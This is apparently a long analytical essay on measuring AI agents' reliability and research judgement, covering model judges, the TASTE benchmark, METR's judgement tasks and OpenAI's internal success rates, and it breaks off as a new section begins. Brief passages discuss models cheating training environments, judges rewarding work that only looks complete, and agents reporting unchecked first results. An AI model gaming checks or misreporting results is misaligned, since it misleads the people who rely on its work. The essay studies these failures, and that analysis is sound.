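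Three or four runs per task give little evidence of high reliability. An agent that fails once in 100 runs passes three in a row 97% of the time, so it looks almost perfect. To be reasonably confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time on one task, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. Judging by published benchmarks, nobody has done this on long tasks, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will soon.

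### Asking a second model to check

The obvious reply is that a second model, rather than a person, can check the first one's work for a few cents, without getting tired by the eightieth result.

ShellBench relied on a model as a reviewer. To measure its accuracy, Koc and colleagues had human annotators grade a sample of individual criteria without seeing the model's verdicts. The model agreed with the humans on 89.9% of 278 decisions. It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the humans had failed, and it failed 16 of the 202 that they had passed.

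If a checker with those error rates reviews 100 finished tasks from an agent that is right 62.5% of the time, it accepts about 57.5 of the 62.5 correct results and about 6 of the 37.5 wrong ones. Wrong results then make up about 9% of what the user receives, down from 37.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, because they treat a verdict on one criterion as a verdict on a whole task, but a reduction close to that size is well worth a few cents.

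Adding another checker would cut the share of wrong results to below 2% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but the share would stay near 9% if both missed the same things. The value of agents checking agents therefore depends mostly on how much their mistakes overlap, and there is reason to expect a good deal of overlap. The twelve models in ShellBench come from six companies, and together they failed the school pick-up criterion in four out of five runs. A second agent that approached the task in the same way would probably also leave it out.

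Reviewing is easier than doing in one respect, because the reviewer can be told what to look for. The judge in ShellBench had a list of short true-or-false statements, written by someone who knew where the traps were. One item was whether the plan covers the pick-up, and most of the difficulty lies in thinking to check that. An ordinary user has no such list, and a user who could write one would have put the requirements in the request.

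Even with the list, the judge gave both a pass and a fail to six of the 40 unchanged submissions that Koc and colleagues had it grade repeatedly. Its fail verdicts on safety were also less reliable than its passes. The annotators confirmed 81 of the 84 safety criteria it had passed but only 10 of the 17 it had failed, so a user who checked every warning would often find nothing wrong.

In software, a checking agent can write and run tests, which give firmer evidence than an opinion. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* measures this skill with 90 tasks in which the agent must work out which tests an existing program lacks and write them. The instructions describe the behaviour to test only in general terms, so much of the work is again deciding what to check. The top models score under 45%, although the newest ones may do better.

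For now, the most practical arrangement may be for agents to review the work and a person to make the final decision. For its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had a screening tool flag 286 suspicious tasks, agents examine each one, and a human researcher make the final decision. Using agents made the large audit manageable, and the process found 200 broken tasks. Five experienced developers who reviewed the same cases without agents found 249, and The Decoder reports that the two reviews agreed in 74% of cases.

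Better checkers would also change how companies train agents. METR suggested in 2025 that if models can judge harder-to-measure qualities, such as documentation and readable code, their judgments could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which might close the gap between code that passes tests and code that is usable. That would work for qualities the judging model can assess, but if it misses the same errors as the agent, training would reward work that only looks complete, and the remaining errors would be harder to find.

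## Judgement where feedback is slow or unclear

Some research choices are hard for anyone to grade. A team that picks one of two projects may wait a year for the result, and it never learns what the other would have produced.

### Judgement, knowledge and execution

Judgement means choosing well when no quick, clear signal shows which choice was right. Research taste is judgement about which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, from which problem to work on for the next year to which of four experiments to run tonight. It also includes knowing which results to trust and when to drop a line of work, according to a summary of Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) in the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*.

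In the training-run example, an engineer needs to know that repeated data can harm a model, and she needs the skill to repair the data loader and restart the run. She needs judgement to decide whether to look into the restart before the learning rate, and whether a two-hour rerun is enough evidence. An agent could have the knowledge and the skill and still make these decisions badly. It would probably say yes if someone asked whether repeated data could explain a bad score, but with nobody asking, it has to think of that explanation itself.

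The opposite failure also occurs. In KellyBench, GLM-5 correctly worked out why it was losing money but didn't change its program.

A good choice can also turn out badly. A researcher who pursues an idea with a 30% chance of major success will usually fail, but may still have chosen well. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of how good anyone's judgement is.

Whether a task needs judgement depends partly on what tests exist. Diagnosing a bad training run would take less judgement if agents could practise on old runs with planted faults.

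METR's time-horizon tasks mostly leave out judgement. The 2025 paper acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. Few of the tasks required agents to use a limited resource efficiently, which researchers with a fixed share of a chip cluster have to do every day. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

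### Why judgement is hard to train and measure

Results come late and depend heavily on luck. Suppose 10% of one researcher's projects succeed and 20% of another's. The number of projects an observer needs from each of them, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.2, n is about 200. The second researcher is twice as good at picking projects, but at ten projects a year, showing the difference would take 20 years. Even then, the difference might come from execution, because a strong engineer can make a mediocre idea succeed.

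Reinforcement learning has the same problem. A coding agent can make thousands of attempts and get a score for each one within minutes. A thousand three-month research projects add up to 250 years of work. A company could run many of them in parallel, but each would need its own computing power.

The alternative is to ask experts which choice was better, without waiting for the outcome. But experts often disagree, and their time is expensive.

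A simpler option is a proxy, something easy to count that tends to go along with good research. A paper's citation count in its first year is an obvious candidate, since no expert is needed to measure it. But citations favour crowded subjects and methods that other people can reuse immediately. A careful experiment that shows an idea doesn't work may save ten teams a month each but hardly get cited. A model trained to maximise early citations would learn to pick fashionable topics.

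A language model's own opinion is also a proxy. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* claims that models used as judges tend to give scores close to the average. If so, their scores would understate the difference between a decent idea and an excellent one, and that difference matters most when a team can pursue only one.

These difficulties may already have affected the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks harder to verify.

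### TASTE: predicting which proposal experts prefer

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, describes the most detailed test of research taste. Joren and Benton work at Anthropic, and Baig was in its fellowship programme. In their benchmark, The AI Safety Taste Evaluation, a model is shown two proposals for research on reducing the risks of AI and has to say which one experienced researchers preferred.

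Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals by people in the fellowship programme and had Claude Opus 4.6 work backwards to questions that could have motivated them. One question was what research would help a team whose defences against malicious instructions score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. After discarding the weak questions and adding some of their own, they had 45, and Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each.

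Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the 135 proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (the standard of a full-time researcher) and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues tested whether the scores reflected more than personal taste by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The table shows the results for proposals that answered the same question.

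| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the experts agreed about as often as they would have by chance, both before and after discussion. Only judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion were clearly better than chance. These made up 65 of the 353 comparisons, or 18%. The discussions may have helped people catch misreadings, or shown them which opinions they could defend.

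Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from the clearest cases, keeping pairs where one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Where a comparison was possible, other researchers' scores agreed with the preferred choice in 77% of pairs, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of expert accuracy.

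The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The worst scored about 41%, and every model except Fable 5 scored within the range that guessing would produce.

That range is wide because the benchmark is small. The standard error for a guesser on 92 pairs is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 5.2 percentage points

About 95% of guessers would therefore score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's 60% is at the edge of that range. It is also the best score of 19 models. If all 19 were guessing independently, there would be a 38% chance that at least one would score about this well. The models judged the same pairs, so their scores aren't really independent, but the calculation shows why one score of 60% is weak evidence of taste.

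The effect of reasoning effort is better evidence that Fable 5's ability is real. Its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it rated each proposal without seeing the other. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats. Luck would be unlikely to produce the same pattern twice, although both tests used the same 92 pairs.

The 77% is uncertain too. It comes from 85 comparisons, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 86% even if they are treated as independent. It also isn't the highest score a model could reach. Suppose the field has a settled view of each pair, and the researcher who supplied the label and the one who checked it each match that view with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

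a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

This gives an a of about 87%, which is what a model would score if it always chose the settled view. On the same assumptions, Fable 5's 60% would mean that it matches the settled view 64% of the time. There may be no settled view. The researchers never carried out the proposals to see which would teach them more, so TASTE measures how well models predict expert opinion, which could be wrong.

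The test used the pairs of proposals that experts found easiest, and the models did badly on them, which is a real weakness. But the experts agreed only about half the time on an ordinary pair, so a team that replaced one reviewer with a model might not notice much difference. A model would be most useful for picking out the few proposals that are clearly good or clearly bad, which most of the models tested couldn't do.

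### Where the models went wrong, and what training would need

Some of the errors on TASTE had little to do with research. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models that changed most also tended to score lower, even though each final score was an average over both orders.

The models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal. They and the human judges were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. Judging by the models' explanations, the question appeared to drive 42% of their predictions when both proposals came from the same question, and 5% when they came from different ones. Removing the question raised accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so this is about three more correct answers.

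This error may be a side effect of making models useful, since a good assistant does what the user asks. A good research adviser, however, will sometimes say that the user is asking the wrong question, or prefer a proposal that answers it less directly because it would uncover something more important.

Examples of expert preferences did not reliably correct these faults. They helped some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. This may be because the models, according to their explanations, often looked up which techniques particular researchers liked and chose the proposal that used them. A model can predict a familiar judge's choice this way without understanding why one idea is better. A model trained on such preferences might likewise learn ten people's tastes without learning to judge an unfamiliar idea.

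Reliable labels are also slow to produce. For every five questions, each of the four researchers spent 90 minutes scoring alone and 60 minutes in discussion. The 45 questions took about 90 hours of expert time and produced 92 usable pairs, or about an hour per pair. A test suite can grade a piece of code in seconds. Baig and colleagues showed that discussion combined with a confidence filter improves the labels, so a larger version is possible, but it would take far more expert time than a coding benchmark of the same size.

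The newest models in the study date from summer 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came later and may do better.

### Anthropic's test of the next step

Anthropic has also measured research taste in its own researchers' work, with more favourable results for the models. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes the comparison, which appears in *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic picked out moments from real sessions of open-ended work with Claude where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave a model the session up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's.

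Claude Opus 4.7's step won 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos's won 60%. According to the blog post, a 50% win rate means that a human researcher's taste is no longer better than the AI's.

That doesn't follow, because Anthropic's comparison included only moments where the researcher had gone wrong. Suppose a researcher makes 100 decisions and 20 of them are mistakes. A model proposes a better step in 12 of those 20 cases, which is the 60% that Mythos achieved. Suppose also that the model's step would have been worse in 30 of the 80 cases where the researcher chose well. Handing every decision to the model would fix 12 mistakes and introduce 30 new ones, yet the model would still score 60% on Anthropic's test.

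It would be fairer to compare the model with a second researcher who was given the same moments and hadn't seen the outcome. If the model beat the original choice 60% of the time, that would look poor if the second researcher did so 80% of the time, but impressive if they managed only 55%. The test could also include moments where the original choice worked, to show how often the model would have replaced a good plan with a worse one.

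The judge is another source of doubt. It has a record of what happened after the researcher's step, but nobody carried out the model's step, so the judge has to guess the consequences. This gives the model an advantage when its proposal sounds sensible and the researcher's step has problems on record. The judge also comes from the same family as the models it assessed, and it may give higher ratings to ideas like those it would have proposed.

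The improvement from Opus 4.7 to Mythos is more informative than either score, because both models faced the same kind of comparison. It suggests that newer models are getting better at seeing alternatives to a bad step. This would already be useful in an assistant that offers a second opinion, because a researcher can easily ignore its poor suggestions, but an agent that works alone has no one to catch them.

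Opus 4.7 scored about 50% on this test and close to that on TASTE, but the two scores can't be compared directly. Guessing would score 50% on TASTE, but nobody knows what it would score on Anthropic's test. If the researcher's step was bad enough, almost any reasonable alternative would beat it.

### METR's evaluation designs and philosophical arguments

METR added judgement tasks to its measurements in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks, which METR chose because they are relevant to automating AI research.

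In one task, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The designer has to judge which ability is worth measuring, how a model might cheat, and whether the results would change anyone's mind. An automatic check can confirm that the evaluation runs, but not that the results would be useful. People also find this hard, as the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro show.

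METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Newsroom America also reports that METR considers newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

The two statements are compatible if the bar is competent work and usefulness is a higher standard. A model could design a sound test of something METR already knows or nobody needs to know. That work might pass as competent, but METR still wouldn't build the test. On this reading, models have become better at designing evaluations that work but haven't yet shown that they can pick ones worth running, a skill closer to research taste.

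Newsroom America does not report how many designs METR scored, so it is unclear how discouraging the lack of useful designs is. If the true rate of useful designs is u, the chance of seeing none among n is (1 − u)^n. With 20 designs, a true rate as high as 14% would still produce no useful ones 5% of the time. With 100 designs, the same would be true of a rate as high as 3%. Even a rate of one in ten might not help METR much, because an expert would have to spend time reading about ten designs closely to find a good one.

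In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Philosophy is an extreme case of unclear feedback because a bad argument can circulate for centuries, whereas a bad experiment may eventually fail to replicate. Models can only be compared with people who have thought carefully about the subject, so the result has the same limitation as TASTE. A model that disagreed with the human scorers for good reasons would lose marks.

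Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. For example, the move from clearly below the bar to borderline above it is hard to interpret because the people who set the bar may change their standards as they see more designs. There is also no equivalent of the usual time horizon for work that graders can't score as a pass or a fail.

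Evidence from daily use also supports this. OpenAI wrote in November that humans are still central to AI development. According to TechRadar's account of that report, OpenAI's agents struggle with research judgement and experiment planning, among other things.

### When trial and error can replace judgement

An agent with poor taste can still make discoveries if it can test ideas cheaply. If a share q of its ideas work and each test costs c, the average cost of finding one that works is:

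c / q

Suppose 20% of a good researcher's ideas work and only 5% of an agent's do. If a test costs $10, the researcher spends an average of $50 on tests per success and the agent spends $200. The $150 difference is less than the cost of a few hours of the researcher's time, so the agent may well be cheaper overall. If a test costs $100,000, the researcher spends $500,000 per success and the agent spends $2 million, so paying someone to choose carefully is clearly worthwhile.

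Running many tests doesn't entirely make up for poor taste, because the results are noisy. Suppose each useless idea has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, and every good idea passes its test. From 100 ideas each, the researcher gets 20 real improvements and four false ones, while the agent gets five real ones and almost five false ones. About half of the agent's apparent discoveries are therefore wrong. Repeating the tests would separate the real improvements from the false ones, though it would take more work. An agent that reports its first positive result without doing this will mislead people about half the time.

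The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible, is nearly ideal for trial and error, because each trial takes minutes and a clock measures the result. But agents still have to come up with the ideas to test, and those in METR's test gained little. The Decoder reports that the project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the program, but that many weren't very original. He praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 as clever.

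Researchers also have to choose what to pursue, which often means deciding which of several small results justifies a large experiment. A trick that speeds up training for a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the large run that would test it may be too expensive to try more than once. Researchers therefore get very few trials from which to learn how to make this decision.

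## How often agents finish real research tasks inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies now hand agents much of the routine work that surrounds large decisions of this kind. OpenAI published two assessments of how well the agents do, on 6 September and 18 November 2026. Unlike most benchmarks, these assessments cover tasks that somebody needed done, but they lack the controls that make a benchmark score easy to interpret.

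### How OpenAI judges the work

A benchmark task comes with a test and a measured human time. A researcher's request to a coding agent has neither, so OpenAI had to estimate both. In September, OpenAI described using an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines records of other agents' work and sorts them. For each task, the results show:

- how long a person would have needed, as an estimate
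- whether the agent succeeded, if the classifier could find out
- whether a person intervened along the way

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to repair a data loader. The record may show that the next job ran, or she may reply that it still crashes. If she closes the session without replying, the outcome is uncertain, and the task is left out of the statistics. OpenAI also removed points from its success chart that were based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

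The September report found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the latest six months needed at least one intervention.

The November figures count only successes without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI also updated its method, so the rates in the two reports aren't directly comparable. The stricter count can leave out a lot of useful work. If more than half of the successes on long tasks in March needed help, an unaided rate of 13% would mean that agents and people together finished over 26% of those tasks.

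### From March to October

The first two rows of the table give the rates OpenAI published in November. The other two give rough time horizons, calculated by fitting METR's logistic curve to those rates and treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoint of each band).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
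| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% horizon lagged because success rates rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

The 80% row is much less certain, because it comes from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. If October's rate for the shorter band had been 44%, the implied 80% horizon would be 9 minutes, and at 48% it would be 26 minutes. Across that range, the 50% horizon would stay between about 1 hour 50 minutes and 2 hours 35 minutes.

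On the same curve, agents have about a 17% chance of finishing a three-day job (24 working hours) unaided. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim in September to have a system that can do some tasks of a few days, if "can" means that it succeeds sometimes, not usually, and if the tasks are well defined and a person directs the work.

### Some coding tasks are near the bottom

OpenAI also reported how often agents succeeded without intervention on each kind of work from 1 August to 18 October. The table adds rates from Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) and a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

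| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Inference and serving code is the software that runs finished models for users. Three of the four lowest rates are for building software, the activity agents are supposed to be best at. Agents therefore still struggle with coding as well as with the rest of research.

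One likely reason is that this code is unusually difficult. It has to run fast across many machines, and a change that passes a small test may still fail under a full load. A training environment has to reward the right behaviour, which is hard to test because a model may find a way to cheat that the environment's designer didn't foresee.

Differences in task length could also explain much of the spread in success rates. On the October curve, agents succeed 79% of the time on tasks of about 18 minutes and 25% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours. Checking a training run for problems may well be a short job, while adding a feature to a serving system may well be a long one. The table gives only one rate for each category, so it doesn't show whether agents are worse at coding than at analysis of the same length.

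The low rate for launching runs may partly reflect teams' caution. A mistake at launch can waste a lot of computing power, so a team might want a person to approve the settings. If the classifier counts that approval as an intervention, the launch is classified as one the agent didn't finish alone, even if its settings were right.

Agents seem good at finding faults in existing software. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were posting fewer requests in one of its main channels for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting had seen attendance fall, and one had stopped holding them. Fortune (2026) overstated this by reporting that several had stopped. These changes fit the 72% for technical questions, and agents' skill at troubleshooting may be why they feel more useful to researchers than you would expect from their 43% on building infrastructure.

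### What the researchers say

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the most detailed account of their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. The models helped implement those ideas.

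For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some pretraining ideas came out of conversations with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, said people came up with every idea they named for both models.

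The models are two months apart, and the evidence for the change is a few people's recollections, so it is weak support for a trend. It is also hard to assign credit for an idea that emerges in a conversation. Still, suggesting how to make a failing idea work is a larger contribution than implementing someone else's plan.

The researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", low-quality output that somebody has to review closely before using it at a larger scale. They also thought people were better than agents at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher believed he was still better at telling which ideas deserved attention, but he had no confidence that this would last.

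OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October shows how much checking such output may need. The next day, the company withdrew three of the model's manuscripts and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). The withdrawals followed a sign error that undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

Despite the complaints, researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without, and output is proportional to headcount, the agents raise output per person by at least two thirds. That is a generous reading, because the trade was hypothetical. In a smaller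 poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus help from a mid-career engineer.

These answers are consistent with the success rates, because an agent that finishes fewer than half of its longer tasks can still be worth having if starting it takes a minute and several can run at once.

### Why the success rates could mislead

Measured success can rise without better agents, because researchers choose what to delegate and their choices change. Suppose agents finish 60% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones, and neither rate improves. If the share of clear tasks rises from 26% to 72% because researchers learn what to hand over, measured success rises from 23% to 46%. That increase equals the whole improvement OpenAI found on two-to-four-hour tasks.

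The bias can also run the other way. If researchers trust a new model enough to give it jobs they would previously have kept, the success rate may understate the progress. Delegation has increased. Infobae reports that agent running time per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each calendar day. Outside the company, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. Many of those requests may have failed.

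OpenAI acknowledges the problem and doesn't claim that its figures isolate a change in ability. METR has had a similar problem in its experiments on developer productivity, where developers helped choose which tasks to include. In February, METR (2026) proposed remedies, including shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, so that more people would follow the rules. An AI company could similarly assign a random sample of its tasks to agents, including those its researchers would rather do themselves.

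Dropping tasks with uncertain outcomes also makes the true success rate harder to estimate. If 46% of the tasks the classifier can label are successes, but it can't label 30% of all tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. It is probably below 46%, because the excluded tasks probably aren't typical. Outcomes are easiest to establish when a program runs or a test passes, and training has helped agents most on those tasks.

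The classifier can also miss the errors described earlier that agents don't notice. In the training-run example, the record would contain a diagnosis, a small edit, a slightly better score and perhaps a thank-you from the engineer. A classifier could reasonably label that a success, because the next crash would happen only after it had labeled the record.

Finally, OpenAI is measuring itself, and it found that it had met the goal it announced a year earlier of having a "research intern" by September 2026. This doesn't justify dismissing the figures, especially since a company trying to impress would be unlikely to publish a 25% success rate on serving code. But nobody outside OpenAI can check how the classifier treated borderline cases.

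### Anthropic's index and Google's chart

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index weights each task by the human working time it takes, according to The Rundown AI. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Infobae reports that none of the measured tasks ran fully autonomously.

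The Rundown AI describes a supervised task in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. OpenAI's November measure might count this as a failure to finish the task alone, if its classifier treats the engineer's answer as an intervention.

Anthropic's index has the advantage of also covering work that nobody delegates. An agent that succeeded at every job it received, but received only a tenth of the work, would score 100% on OpenAI's measure and 10% on Anthropic's. But a task counts toward the index only once Claude's part in it passes a threshold. If one kind of work takes up 20% of everyone's time, a small improvement that moves it past the threshold adds 20 points. The rise since February may therefore look more sudden than the change in ability behind it. Some of the ratings also come from Claude, which is rating work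 done by Claude models.

Google released a chart like OpenAI's with its Gemini 4 Argon model in September, according to Naam's November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Naam reads the chart as showing that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about nine minutes. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show how fast that task length is growing.

### Naam's case against the benchmark projections

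Naam, a technology writer, uses these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. After adjusting OpenAI's rates upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, he puts the company's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. (The unadjusted calculation above happens to give the same figure, but its wide margin makes the match partly luck.)

He compares this with a projection from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for models. Among the models METR tested, each five-point increase on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so a new model's score gives an estimate of its horizon when METR hasn't measured it. The projected horizon is about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the internal figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the internal figure. The horizon in AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's widely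 read 2025 scenario of very fast progress, is more than 100 times the internal figure.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the predicted progress. It equals about five doublings, which would take agents 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected.

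#### How much of the gap is a difference in definitions

Part of the factor of 33 comes from the projection. The longest 80% horizon Naam shows from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The increase from four hours to nine assumes that the index still predicts horizons as it did for earlier models.

The two measures also use times from different people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed experts who were new to the code. A researcher at OpenAI may have written the code, and Naam accepts that such an expert could be up to ten times faster. If the researcher is ten times faster, 16 minutes of their time equals 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale, and four hours is only 1.5 times as long.

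Ten is the upper end, and the correction may not apply in full. OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human" would take. Familiarity explains none of the gap if the classifier estimated the time for a capable person new to the work, but it could explain most of the gap if the estimate was for the researcher who made the request. A model working from a session record could easily switch between the two, and such errors would place some long jobs among the short ones and lower the 80% horizon further.

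Requests that are too vague or impossible to complete shorten the measured 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 10% of requests were like this. Measured success would then reach 80% only where the agent succeeded on 89% of the rest. On a curve as flat as October's, the 80% horizon would look almost three times too short, and the 50% horizon 1.4 times too short. If 20% of requests were impossible to complete, there would be no 80% horizon. Naam corrects for this and finds that his conclusions hardly change, though the correction depends on knowing how many such requests there were.

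Some of these vague requests may belong in the count. A colleague given one would ask a question or guess what was meant, and agents often do neither well. Excluding them makes the comparison with benchmarks fairer but removes some of the messiness that Naam wanted to measure.

#### Whether the gap is growing

These differences wouldn't slow growth if they stayed the same from month to month, so they don't count against Naam's second claim. The choice of success rate matters more. Doubling every four months would have multiplied both horizons by 3.4 between March and October. On the rough calculation above, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 and the 80% horizon by only 1.3. At 50%, growth on real research work was only moderately slower than the benchmark trend. Naam's conclusion is much stronger at 80%, but the estimate there is also the least stable.

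Four or five months is a short time to measure growth over, and this period was unusual. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of its possible cyber abilities, so researchers may have had to use weaker models for some of their work. They were also delegating far more than before, and if the additional tasks were harder, the success rate would have understated the models' progress. These explanations are plausible but untested, and a few more months of data should show whether the 80% horizon has really stalled.

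#### How forecasters and METR see it

METR had already conceded much of the point about levels when it said that horizons would differ widely between kinds of work. Newsroom America relays MIT Technology Review's view that people often misread the original plot because its measures are complex. Naam credits the AI 2027 forecasters with warning that horizons on real tasks might lag well behind those on benchmarks. His criticism therefore applies more to the popular reading of the charts than to the people who made them.

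In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to argue against a critic who had said that rapid growth on METR's tasks and similar measures points to very short timelines. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi describes how the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano shortened their timelines the same month, after METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. He considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility.

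That argument is based on how fast models are improving and Naam's on how reliably they finish a given job, so both sets of observations could be right. Agents that fail often may still speed up research if people can discard the failures with little effort. But a forecast in which agents work alone for weeks requires them to be reliable on long tasks, and OpenAI's 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks is far below that.

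## Whether gains in coding carry over to other research skills

Many people expect the remaining limits to fall because agents keep getting better at code. There are at least four separate claims behind this expectation, and they are easy to confuse:

- Practice at coding teaches general skills, such as planning and recovering from errors.
- Researchers can rewrite many of their tasks as code with checkable results.
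- Coding agents can build the training tasks for other skills.
- Faster coding speeds up the research that removes the limits.

Only the claim about general skills depends on transfer, where training in one skill improves another. The other three claims could be true even if coding practice taught a model only coding.

### Coding practice as general training

The argument for general skills has three premises and a conclusion:

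1. Coding and other research work use the same skills, such as planning, checking and recovering from mistakes.
2. Training on coding tasks improves those skills, and not only knowledge of code.
3. The model uses the improved skills on tasks that don't look like code.
4. So coding practice makes an agent better at the rest of research.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) conclude in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that their training on coding tasks taught a model "a way of finishing work". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees a definite transfer from mathematical reasoning to AI research. In a spring 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he notes that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians or in other theoretical fields. But OpenAI presumably hired those people because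 they were good at more than mathematics, so their careers are weak evidence of what a model learns from mathematics alone.

"Planning" may also mean different things in different jobs. A programmer often gets an error message within seconds, while a researcher may have to plan around a result that stays ambiguous for weeks. Pachocki replies that long projects in both fields involve similar uncertainty. In a year-long coding project, everyone may agree on what counts as success but still not know what to do on the first day. This is a fair reply, but a company can't run many year-long projects as training tasks.

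Another worry is that reinforcement learning adds no skills and only makes a model favour some of the strategies it already has. Such training could still help a lot. For example, a model that can test its work but rarely does would become more useful if training made it test regularly.

The premise that coding skills carry over to other research tasks is the hardest to defend, because training can also suppress approaches that other tasks need. Researchers have tested whether this happens by training a model on one kind of task and measuring its performance on others.

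### What the training studies found

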